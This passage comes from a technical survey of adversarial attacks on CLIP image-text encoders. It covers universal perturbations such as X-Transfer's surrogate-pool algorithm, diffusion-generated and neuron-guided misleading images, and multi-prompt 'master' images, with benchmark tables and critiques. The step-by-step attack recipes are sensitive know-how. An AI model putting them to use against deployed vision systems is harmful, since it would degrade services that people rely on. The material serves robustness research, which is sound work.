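For a small perturbation, the universal attack moves each pixel value in the direction that raises the average loss, even if that is the wrong direction for some images. The arithmetic is the same as for transfer, with images in place of models. If all the slopes are the same size and 60% of the images have the same slope sign at each pixel value, the attacker needs about five times the budget of individual attacks to raise the average loss by the same amount. If the signs were random from one image to the next, a pattern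 fitted to 1,024 images would have only about 2.5% of the effect of individual attacks on those images and no effect on new ones. A universal perturbation can therefore work only if CLIP is sensitive to similar changes in many different images.

Experiments also support a larger budget. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) settled on 12/255 in *One Perturbation is Enough*. They found that their universal attack was much weaker at 4/255, and that raising the budget from 12/255 to 16/255 added little.

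In return, applying a universal perturbation takes only one addition per pixel value, whereas a 100-step PGD attack runs the encoder forwards and backwards 100 times for every picture. The person applying the perturbation also needs no gradients, labels or copy of CLIP. Huang and colleagues, who developed the X-Transfer attack, have published a collection of ready-made patterns.

### AdvCLIP, ETU and C-PGC

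*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has the victim's pretrained encoder but doesn't know what the owner uses it for. It trains a generator to turn a fixed noise input into a patch, then pastes that patch into the bottom right corner of every image. The patch replaces about 3% of the image's pixels outright, so it doesn't follow the usual ℓ∞ limit.

The generator learns to push each attacked image's embedding away from the clean one and from the matching text. It also learns to disrupt the relations between embeddings. For each image j, AdvCLIP turns the cosine distances d to the other images into probabilities:

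p(i|j) = (2 − (dᵢⱼ − ρⱼ)) / Σₖ (2 − (dⱼₖ − ρⱼ))

Here ρⱼ is the distance from j to its nearest neighbour, and closer images get higher probabilities. The generator is trained to make the probabilities for the attacked images as different as possible from those for the clean ones. A pattern that moved every embedding in the same way would leave most of these relations intact, so this part of the loss rewards patterns that move different images' embeddings differently.

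When a trained classifier used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as its encoder, one such patch caused wrong answers on 99.73% of ImageNet images. The rate was 89.87% for ViT-L/14 and 60.41% for ResNet-101, each with its own patch. Zhou and colleagues also took a perturbation that an older method had computed for a single image and added it to other images. This lowered ViT-B/16's image-text retrieval score by at most 14.5 points on two datasets, while their patch lowered it by up to 66.

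Later methods do not assume that the attacker has the victim's encoder. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduced ETU, which runs PGD on one surrogate and changes pixel values across the whole image by up to 12/255. To keep the pattern from fitting the surrogate too closely, ETU also cuts random pieces out of the pattern, enlarges each to full size and trains it to work as an attack too. Some of this training uses blended pictures, made by mixing two enlarged crops of one image and adding a faint copy of another image.

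In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model had to find the right caption for a picture. A pattern built on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 succeeded on 88.5% of Flickr30K pictures against the same model, 56.8% against OpenAI's ResNet-50 and 20.9% against its ViT-L/14. Without the cropping and blending, the success rate dropped to 42.5% against the ResNet-50 but barely changed against ViT-L/14 (20.6%). Zhang and colleagues built and tested the pattern on the same images, but that probably isn't why it worked, because its success rates were even higher on a second dataset, MSCOCO.

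Fang and colleagues' method, C-PGC, returns to a trained generator and reverses CLIP's own training. It treats the correct captions as mismatches and a set of very different captions as matches:

minimise log [ S_true / (S_true + S_far) ]

S_true and S_far are sums of the exponentiated similarities between the attacked image and each group of captions. When Fang and colleagues picked the "far" captions at random, the success rate fell from 90.1% to 61.9%, with ALBEF, another image-text model, as both surrogate and victim. During training, the generator also receives the embedding of the picture's own caption, so its output can vary between pictures. The perturbation is universal only if the attacker fixes that input after training.

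C-PGC also replaces one word in each text, which makes its retrieval results hard to compare with ETU's and its JPEG compression test hard to interpret. In that test, a perturbation built on ALBEF succeeded 43.1% of the time against a CLIP Vision Transformer before compression and 41.3% after. The image perturbation may survive compression well, or the changed word may account for much of the success.

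| Method | What the attacker has | What the attacker changes | Tasks in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | The victim's encoder | A corner patch | Retrieval, trained classifiers |
| ETU | One surrogate | Every pixel, up to 12/255 | Retrieval, captioning, locating objects |
| C-PGC | One surrogate | Every pixel, up to 12/255, and one word | Retrieval, captioning, locating objects, checking statements |
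| X-Transfer | 16 to 64 surrogates | Every pixel, up to 12/255 | Zero-shot classification, retrieval, captioning, answering questions |

Of the four, only X-Transfer's original tests included zero-shot classification with class prompts.

### How X-Transfer builds its pattern

X-Transfer uses a simple loss and a large pool of surrogates. With φᵢ and ψᵢ for the encoders of surrogate i, the two objectives are

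untargeted: minimise the average of cos(φᵢ(x+δ), φᵢ(x)) over δ

targeted: maximise the average of cos(φᵢ(x+δ), ψᵢ(t)) over δ, for a text t that the attacker chooses

The average runs over the images and over the surrogates in use. Neither objective needs labels. The surrogates' embeddings can have different lengths, because X-Transfer averages their losses and not the embeddings themselves. The untargeted version works as follows:

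1. Start from a random pattern δ, and give every surrogate a reward R and a selection count of zero.
2. Draw 1,024 ImageNet pictures and add δ to all of them.
3. Select the k surrogates with the highest selection scores.
4. Compute the loss on each selected surrogate, and update its reward to a moving average of its losses.
5. Move every value of δ by 0.5/255 against the sign of the average gradient, then return it to within 12/255.

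One pass over ImageNet takes about 1,250 of these steps. The selection score comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide plays between slot machines with unknown payouts:

score = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

nᵢ is the number of times the attack has selected surrogate i, and n is the total for all surrogates. The loss is the similarity between clean and attacked embeddings, so a high reward means the pattern hasn't yet fooled that surrogate. The second term favours surrogates that the attack has rarely tried.

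For example, suppose that after 400 selections three of the surrogates have these records:

| Surrogate | Reward | Times selected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 40 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 40 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.3 | 10 | 1.39 |

Surrogate C comes first because its low reward comes from only ten trials, and A comes before B because the pattern has barely moved A's embeddings. The second term stays fairly large throughout the run. With 16 surrogates and four selections per step, it is still about 0.23 for a typical surrogate at the end. A surrogate whose loss is 0.1 below the typical one would therefore still be selected roughly half as often, so the rule favors some surrogates but continues to use them all.

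For the targeted attack, high similarity means success, so the reward needs the opposite sign. Huang and colleagues describe that behaviour but also write that the loss serves as the reward in both cases.

### Success against nine victims

The pools contain 16, 32 and 64 encoders, from which the attack selects 4, 8 and 16 respectively at each step. Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine other models. Five are OpenAI's (two ResNets and the three Vision Transformers), and four come from other groups: a SigLIP ViT-B/16, EVA-E/14, a ViT-H/14 and a ViT-bigG/14.

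The success rate is the share of clean accuracy that the pattern removes, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives averages over the nine victim models. "One surrogate" uses X-Transfer's loss with a single surrogate model instead of a pool, and Meta-UAP is an older attack built on three supervised ImageNet classifiers.

| Dataset | Meta-UAP | ETU | C-PGC | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
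|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 70.2% | 63.7% | 72.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Food101 | 46.0% | 47.1% | 51.3% | 49.9% | 74.8% | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 73.5% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 30.9% | 34.1% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 28.5% | 31.1% | 38.1% | 26.3% | 52.1% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
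| STL-10 | 25.9% | 27.5% | 28.2% | 19.2% | 46.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 28.4% | 31.0% | 37.9% | 27.6% | 50.7% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Average | 50.8% | 49.8% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

The earlier methods and the single surrogate all average about 50%, so the special designs of ETU and C-PGC give little or no advantage over an attack on supervised classifiers. AdvCLIP's patches average only about 3%. They work well on the encoder the attacker has but hardly at all on others.

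Huang and colleagues also plot the rates for each victim separately, and X-Transfer beats every earlier method on all nine, on every dataset. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, they list the most common answers under attack. The model labels 99.2% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images "ray", but only 1% of the images show rays, so its accuracy is at most 1.8%. It labels 87.6% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images "ship", which limits its accuracy to about 22%. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 95.2% for the same model on CIFAR-10 without an attack.

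These answers also explain why the success rates on CIFAR-10 stay below 90%. Unlike a perturbation computed for one image, a universal one contains no information about any particular image's label. If it makes the model give the same answer every time, the model still classifies images of that class correctly. With ten equally sized classes and a clean accuracy of 95%, this gives a success rate of 89%.

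No pool contains any of the victims, but the pool of 64 includes close relatives of the four non-OpenAI victims, such as a larger SigLIP model trained on the same image collection and a slightly different EVA-E/14. None of the pools contains an OpenAI model, so the five OpenAI victims are the better test of whether the pattern holds for models trained differently.

### What the pool and the selection rule add

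Going from one surrogate to 16 raises the average success rate by 20.8 points. Doubling the pool to 32 adds 4.4 points, and doubling it again adds 2.0.

The mix of encoders changes along with their number. Vision Transformers make up half of the smallest pool and 23 of the 32 encoders in the next one. Huang and colleagues found that patterns built on ResNets did poorly against Vision Transformers, while patterns built on Vision Transformers also worked against convolutional models. Better surrogates could therefore account for part of the gain. The larger pools also contain near-duplicates, including pairs of encoders that seem to be consecutive checkpoints from one training run, which may be one reason the last doubling helped so little.

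The choice of images matters less than the choice of encoders. When Huang and colleagues built the pattern from MSCOCO images rather than ImageNet, with the pool of 16 encoders, the average fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The loss also matters, since ETU's loss with the same pool reached only 48.2%, slightly less than ETU achieves with one surrogate. Huang and colleagues don't explain why ETU's loss gains nothing from more surrogates.

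To test the selection rule, they compared it with two alternatives on the pool of 16:

| Way of selecting surrogates | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 66.9% |
| Half at random, half by highest reward | 69.0% |
| X-Transfer's rule | 69.2% |

X-Transfer attributes its success mainly to the reward, but the figures don't support this. Selecting surrogates at random from the pool is already 18.5 points better than using a single surrogate, and selecting them by reward adds only another 2.3. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore comes from using many surrogates.

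A large pool is practical because the attack doesn't have to use every encoder at every step. With the pool of 16, selecting one encoder per step took 0.3 GPU-days, compared with 8.0 for using all 16, and Huang and colleagues report comparable success rates.

### Universal perturbations with a chosen answer

For the targeted version, Huang and colleagues chose ten texts, one of which describes a shark flying over a bridge. They added the target text to each dataset's list of classes and counted a success whenever it scored highest. Averaged over the nine victims and ten texts, the pool of 64 gave these rates:

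| Dataset | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% |
| GTSRB | 98.9% |
| STL-10 | 92.7% |
| Food101 | 79.6% |
| SUN397 | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | 57.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 54.5% |
| Average | 80.4% |

The targeted attack does better than the untargeted one on STL-10 by more than 35 points, although targeted attacks are normally harder. This is at least partly because none of the pictures shows a flying shark, the extra class, so a perturbation that produces that answer every time can reach 100%. The targeted objective also pulls every image towards a single text, whereas the untargeted one only moves images away from where they started, which may not change the label.

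An ordinary classifier wouldn't have the attacker's sentence on its list of classes. If the owner removed it, the true class might score highest again, because the attack does nothing to lower the scores of the other classes. A more useful test for zero-shot classification would target a class already on the list, for example by trying to get ImageNet pictures of every kind classified as "goldfish".

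Pool size matters less here than in the untargeted case. The average rises from 75.8% with 16 encoders to 79.7% with 32 and 80.4% with 64.

### Buildings that CLIP takes for cheese

Untargeted perturbations usually look like meaningless texture, but X-Transfer's look like buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense writing, and they become clearer as the surrogate pool grows. Huang and colleagues suggest that these patterns reflect the surrogates' training images. To test this, they built patterns on four CLIP encoders further trained on aerial and satellite images. Those patterns looked like aerial images whether the pictures used to build them came from ImageNet or the aerial collection, so the visible content comes from the encoders.

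This fits the idea that CLIP models share features and that using a large pool of models finds them. People see buildings in the perturbation, but CLIP's answers have little to do with buildings, so the shared features may well have no simple name. On SUN397, ViT-L/14's most common answer is "cheese factory" (30.7%), and on Food101 its top three answers are all cheese dishes. On the traffic signs, its most common answer is a warning of ice (76.0%).

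Adversarially fine-tuned encoders still recognise most of the pictures under X-Transfer's pattern, so the pattern must leave enough information to identify them. Its strength alone doesn't explain the damage either, since an ETU pattern built on a ResNet-50 with the same 12/255 budget averages 25.2%, a third of X-Transfer's best result.

The pattern could instead overwhelm the picture inside the encoder. Suppose it adds roughly the same vector d to every image embedding. Ignoring the change in length, the score of class k becomes

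u·t̂ₖ + d·t̂ₖ

The last term is a fixed bonus for each class, whatever the image shows. If one class gets a much larger bonus than the rest, the model predicts that class for almost every image, as happens with "ray" on CIFAR-100. This version is compatible with shared features, since d has to point in a similar direction relative to the class prompts in many encoders.

How strongly the pattern affects the answer seems to depend on the picture. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so when enlarged they contain little fine detail to compete with a pattern made at 224 pixels. STL-10 has sharper pictures of nearly the same kinds of objects, and its success rate is 57.1%, compared with 87.6% for CIFAR. On ImageNet, ViT-L/14's most common answer, "jay", accounts for only 18.0% of its answers, so either the bonuses are more even or the picture still has a large influence. The chatbot LLaVA, which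 uses the same encoder, described one attacked river landscape as a book cover with a river and a building on it. The river was in the original picture, and the book cover and building resemble the writing and buildings that people see in the pattern.

Huang and colleagues' comparisons don't include random noise. Inkawhich and colleagues found that noise at 16/255 had very little effect on CLIP, but noise lacks the large shapes of these patterns. A closer control would subtract the pattern instead of adding it, which keeps its strength and shapes but, to first order, moves the embedding the opposite way. Far fewer errors would show that the direction matters, as the shared-feature account predicts, while a similar number would mean that strength and shapes are enough to explain the attack.

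### Adversarially fine-tuned encoders

Huang and colleagues also tested the attack on two CLIP encoders fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA at 2/255. The table also includes two variants of X-Transfer. One penalises the overall size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel, and the other makes a patch that can replace pixels completely. The figures for the ordinary encoders come from the pool of 64.

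| Victim | 12/255 limit | Penalty on overall size | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary encoders | 75.6% | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| FARE | 13.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% |
| TeCoA | 6.6% | 27.0% | 95.8% |

Both encoders keep most of their accuracy under the 12/255 limit, although it is six times the limit used in their training. On ImageNet, the pattern removes only 5.9% of FARE's accuracy and 3.0% of TeCoA's. Both encoders do worst on the traffic signs, at 33.0% and 17.9%.

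Despite these low rates, the robust encoders may still be vulnerable to other universal perturbations at 12/255, because every encoder in the pools had ordinary training and the attack never searched for weaknesses in robust ones. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the FARE encoder's own gradients to compute a separate perturbation for each image, a budget of 4/255 removed about 69% of its accuracy on 13 datasets. An attacker could run X-Transfer on a pool of published robust encoders, and the results would show how much protection remains against a universal perturbation made for them.

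The patch removes about 96% of accuracy whether or not the encoder was fine-tuned. FARE and TeCoA fine-tuned these encoders only on small changes to each pixel value, but a patch can turn a black pixel white.

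## Attacks without a pixel limit, including images made by diffusion models

Unrestricted attacks drop the pixel limit for the whole image, whereas adversarial patches drop it for only one part. The attacker may recolour a photograph, redraw its background or use an image generator to produce a new picture. Instead of staying within a pixel limit, the attacker must ensure that people still see the original class or, if the picture is new, agree on what it shows.

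### Why someone has to check the label

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turn this condition into a formal definition. Write P(k | x) for the share of people who would give image x the label k, and suppose the classifier f labels the original image x correctly. The altered image x′ then has to satisfy

argmaxₖ P(k | x′) = argmaxₖ P(k | x), and f(x′) ≠ argmaxₖ P(k | x′)

They also require x′ to look about as unmodified to people as a real image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) drops this requirement. The contest it proposes accepts any image that is unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, however the attacker made it. This version seems more relevant for a classifier that runs without human supervision, because nobody would notice the alteration.

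Unlike a small perturbation, a large edit can change the true class. If it turns a wolf into a husky, "husky" is the correct label. The text given to an image generator isn't a reliable label either, because the generator may leave out the object or draw a different one.

An attack that searches generated pictures for classifier errors also collects pictures with wrong labels. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures labelled "dog", but 20 of them show something else. A classifier identifies those 20 correctly and misclassifies 20 of the 980 that do show dogs. Only 2% of the pictures are wrongly labelled, but an attack that keeps every picture the classifier doesn't call "dog" ends up with 40 pictures, half of them wrongly labelled.

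*Defuse* (2021) gives some evidence of this. Annotators agreed slightly less about generated digits from regions where a classifier made mistakes than about other generated digits. For *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of diffusion-generated images, 679 qualified workers checked a sample and reached 91.09% agreement. Ordinary photographs have the problem too. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new human labels for ImageNet's validation images and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones.

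### Two ways to attack with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to recover images from noisy versions. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt or a class name. Many models work on a latent, a compressed representation of the image that a decoder turns back into pixels.

One route edits a real photograph through its latent z. With D for the process that turns a latent into an image, the attack is roughly

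maximise L(D(z+δ), y) over δ, while keeping the content of the image similar

A small change to the latent z can move an edge or replace a texture, which changes many pixel values by large amounts. DiffAttack, one of the attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, optimises the latent and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the image's layout. Another, ACA, searches along a low-dimensional surface in the latent space. It approximates the gradient through the denoising steps because computing it exactly would take a lot of computation.

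The other route generates a new image and lets the victim's gradient steer each step. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, describe the general form. For a picture of class y that the victim should label c, each step follows

(direction towards a natural image of class y) + s·∇ log p(c | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the partly denoised image, p(c | xₜ) is the victim's probability for the wrong class, and s sets the strength of the attack. *ScoreAdv* (2025) does this by taking an ordinary denoising step and then perturbing the result with the victim's gradient. In an attack on CLIP, p would be the softmax over the class prompts, and both methods would need the encoder's weights.

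An attack without a pixel limit can still produce only a small perturbation of the familiar kind. Collins and colleagues point out that when an ordinary classifier guides a diffusion model, the image often barely differs from the one the model would have generated without guidance, and that small difference is the perturbation. A guided attack on CLIP could easily produce the same result, since changing each pixel value by one step is enough to make CLIP fail.

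Collins and colleagues' own method, NatADiff, tries to avoid this. At each diffusion step, it estimates the finished picture, transforms that estimate in several ways and averages the attacked classifier's scores over the copies, so that fragile pixel patterns tend to cancel out. It also steers the picture towards the overlap between the true class and the wrong one. The researchers report that NatADiff's images fool other classifiers far more often than those of earlier methods, and fool the attacked classifier about as often. The images fool the attacked classifier partly because they contain features of the wrong class, so it is more important for people to check what they show.

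### People notice the edits

Papers often claim that unrestricted attacks are invisible to people. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with 346 participants, each of whom rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, not CLIP.

| Attack | Type | Success against the model | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
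|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues would have considered real and attacked images practically equal at a gap of 0.2 points. The smallest gap is 1.1 points, for AdvPP, which rarely fools the model. The most successful attack, Natural Color Fool, is also the easiest to notice.

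An attack may need to make larger changes to fool a robust model, so the same methods might produce subtler edits against an undefended CLIP model. We can't estimate how much subtler from these ratings.

The participants judged whether each image looked modified, not what it showed. A badly recoloured lizard is still recognisable as a lizard, while an image that looks natural could show the wrong animal. The second case is a particular concern with ACA, because Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. The ratings don't establish that people would still give these pictures the original label.

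Automated substitutes for human raters did poorly. Several common measures of image quality, taken together, ranked Natural Color Fool best. TOPIQ, which compares each attacked image with its original, matched the human ratings most closely, but its correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3. GPT-4o correctly labelled 95.8% of the real photographs as real and 88.7% of DiffAttack's images as modified, but only 29.5% of AdvPP's. It is cheaper than human raters, since rating 2,966 images costs about $5, while a study with enough participants costs about £215 per attack.

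Fazlija and colleagues also tested the attacked images on four other classifiers that had not been adversarially trained. How natural an attack's images looked to people was almost unrelated to how widely they transferred.

### Misleading objects found through CLIP's neurons

Direct measurements on zero-shot CLIP are harder to find. Yang and colleagues show unbounded outputs from their generator, but they tested CLIP only on versions limited to 10/255. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) attack zero-shot CLIP with newly generated images. Their method uses no gradients and doesn't alter the images after generation.

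They start from the neurons of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the individual units in its layers. A neuron has little direct effect on the embedding, and switching one off reveals little because others compensate. They therefore measure how much each neuron contributes through the attention layers that come after it. For a given neuron, this contribution matters on fewer than 2% of images, and it points in roughly the same direction every time. Since that direction rₙ lies in the space that images share with texts, they can approximate it as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

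rₙ ≈ Σⱼ γₙⱼ·ψ(tⱼ)

The texts tⱼ with non-zero weights describe the neuron. Many neurons combine unrelated things. One has "yacht" and "cabriolet" among its top words, so a boat in a picture might push the embedding towards cars.

The attack looks for such overlaps. For a true class a and a wrong class b, let v = ψ(b) − ψ(a), the direction that increases the score of b relative to that of a.

1. From layers 8 to 10, take the 100 neurons whose directions have the largest dot product with v, ignoring the sign.
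2. Score each of the 30,000 most common English words by Σₙ γₙⱼ(v·rₙ), which is high if the word has a large weight in neurons that favour b. Remove synonyms of b and keep the top 25 words.
3. Ask the language model LLaMA3 for 50 short picture descriptions that include a and as many of these words as possible, but not b. Discard any that mention b, and pick ten at random.
4. Generate ten pictures from each description with DeepFloyd IF, a diffusion model.
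5. Remove by hand every picture that shows b or doesn't show a.

(One sentence in the paper swaps the two classes, but the instructions to LLaMA3 make the order clear.)

CLIP then chose between the two class names. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs, for each of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The controls replace the chosen neurons with random ones, describe the neurons by the effect of switching them off, or skip the neurons and use the words whose embeddings are most similar to v.

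| True class → wrong class | Random neurons | Switching-off effect | Similar words | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 9.7 |

The random-neuron control pictures are also crowded with odd objects, yet they hardly ever fool CLIP, so clutter alone isn't enough to fool it. Maps of which regions contributed to the wrong answer also highlight the added objects.

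The full method's advantage over similar words is less certain for some pairs. For bird → frog, the difference is 3, while the standard deviations are 4.5 for the full method and 2.9 for similar words. Dog → deer is by far the clearest result, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The average success rate of about 10% is low compared with pixel attacks, which succeed almost every time. The rate may be somewhat higher among the valid pictures, because the counts appear to be out of all 100 generated pictures, including those Gandelsman and colleagues removed. A longer list of classes could also raise the rate, though some of the increase would come from CLIP making ordinary mistakes on strange pictures.

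The label check is the weak point because Gandelsman and colleagues did the filtering themselves and don't report any measure of agreement between independent judges. With five or six successes per 100 pictures, a few doubtful decisions could change a result considerably. Gandelsman and colleagues also report no measure of image quality and no results for other CLIP models.

The attack needs little compute, since a single A100 GPU was enough for all the experiments and the attack doesn't optimise each picture separately. Its pictures may also survive resizing or JPEG compression better than perturbed ones, because neither is likely to remove an object that people can easily see.

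### When CLIP judges whether the meaning has survived

An attacker can also search for words by trial and error. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, fill in a sentence with slots for an animal's colour, pose, background, weather and so on, and have Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draw it. A genetic algorithm keeps and recombines the sentences that score best on

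share of pictures misclassified + 0.1 × CLIP similarity to "a photo of a {animal}"

A supervised ResNet-101 misclassified 84.7% of the pictures, which covered ten kinds of animals. It misclassified 36.5% when the same slots were filled with random words, and 4.1% when the prompt just asked for a picture of the animal. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" often caused errors, and Zhu and colleagues found that similar conditions also cause errors on real photographs. The search uses 20 sentences and up to eight generations for each animal. At eight pictures per sentence, that could mean about 1,280 pictures per animal, which would be expensive with a commercial service.

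The second term, which uses CLIP similarity, is meant to keep the animal in the picture, but it can do little more than break ties between sentences that fool the classifier equally often. CLIP's similarities for matching and unrelated texts typically differ by about 0.2, which the weight of 0.1 reduces to 0.02. With eight pictures per sentence, fooling the classifier on one more picture adds 0.125. The success rate counts any answer other than the requested animal, so a picture in which fog completely hides the animal would count as a success.

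Giving CLIP more weight wouldn't solve this if CLIP were also the victim. The attack would then have to lower the margin while keeping the similarity to the true class high. It could easily do both by showing both classes in the same picture, which a valid attack must avoid. Such a filter would also discard pictures of dogs that people easily recognise but CLIP doesn't, and these are the most interesting failures. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness*, which also uses CLIP as the judge, has the same problem when it evaluates CLIP.

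A different model would be a better judge, but it might make the same mistakes as CLIP. Having people check a random sample would show how often the automatic judge is wrong.

### Images that match many prompts

The CLIPMasterPrints of Freiberger and colleagues, single images that match many texts at once, come from the objective

maximise minₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)) over x

Using the minimum makes the search work on whichever text currently fits worst. In addition to altering photographs by up to 15/255, the researchers made images with no pixel limit in two ways. The first method starts from random pixels and follows the gradient. The second tries out latents for the decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion and keeps those whose images score well, without using gradients or running any denoising steps.

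They aimed one image of each kind at the titles of ten famous paintings. The last column comes from separate images aimed at 25 ImageNet classes.

| Image | What people see | Similarity to the ten titles | Genuine photographs outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real paintings | The painting | 0.27 to 0.33 (own title) | – |
| Gradient search from random pixels | Noise | 0.54 to 0.55 | 99.92% |
| Photograph altered by up to 15/255 | The photograph, with artefacts | 0.45 to 0.49 | 99.76% |
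| Search without gradients | Nothing recognisable | 0.32 to 0.38 | 97.92% |

The gradient-free search needs only CLIP's scores, but making the image for the paintings took more than half a million queries (18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each).

These images threaten image search more than classification. The first image would rank above the real painting in a search for "Mona Lisa", and the same would happen for the other nine titles. A classifier choosing among the ten titles would label the image wrongly but with low confidence, because the image's similarities to the titles are almost tied, at 0.54 and 0.55. With a scale factor of 100, no title would get a probability above roughly 20%.

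Narrowing the modality gap protects the model less than the results against images made before the adjustment suggest. When Freiberger and colleagues made new images for the adjusted model, the one from the gradient search still outscored 63.2% of the genuine photographs, and the altered photograph outscored 44.6%. They also trained the model to assign such images to a special label. This blocked the old images, but a new search found one that worked as well as before. A separate detector told altered photographs from clean ones with 99% accuracy, but Freiberger and colleagues made its training and test images with the same method and describe no attack designed to evade it.

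### Which images count

The definition settles some cases easily and leaves others to the strictness of the label check.

| Image | What people see | CLIP's answer | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse among objects that CLIP associates with cars | A horse, no car | "Automobile" | Yes |
| A dog next to a deer | A dog and a deer | "Deer" | No |
| A dog with a "BIRD" sticker | A dog | "Bird" | Yes, if visible changes are allowed |
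| An animal that could be a dog or a wolf | No agreement | Either | No |
| A CLIPMasterPrint made from random pixels | No object | Any class | No |
| A CLIPMasterPrint made from a photograph | The photograph's subject | A wrong class | Yes |

An added object is legitimate as long as it doesn't make the wrong label true. CLIP is wrong if it calls a horse an automobile because of the horse's surroundings, but "deer" correctly describes part of a picture that shows a dog and a deer. Brown and colleagues' rules exclude pictures like the latter, since every judge must be sure that one class is present and the other absent. The rules also require the object being classified to fill at least half of the image with nothing in front of it, and many of the crowded pictures from the neuron-based attack would probably fail that test. The sticker Fort put on a photograph of a dog leaves the animal recognisable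 but breaks the extra condition that the image must look unmodified.

The ambiguous animal fails because there is no agreed answer for CLIP to get wrong. Fazlija and colleagues define the correct label as the most common human label, so a picture that 51% of people call a dog could count if CLIP says "wolf". They avoid such close calls in their own image set by using photographs with a single clear object. Brown and colleagues instead reject an image if any of at least three judges is unsure. This is safer but loses valid images. If three judges each independently recognise a clear dog 90% of the time, all three will recognise it in only 73% of such pictures.

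An image of noise has no true class, so it can't be an unrestricted adversarial example in this sense, however well it matches the prompts. Freiberger and colleagues call it a fooling image. It fits the broad definition of an input designed to produce a wrong output, and a good classifier should be able to reject it. Zero-shot CLIP can't reject it without an extra rule, because it always picks one of the prompts. The version made from a photograph has a true class, so it counts if CLIP gets that class wrong. A high similarity to many other texts isn't enough, because the true class could still score highest.
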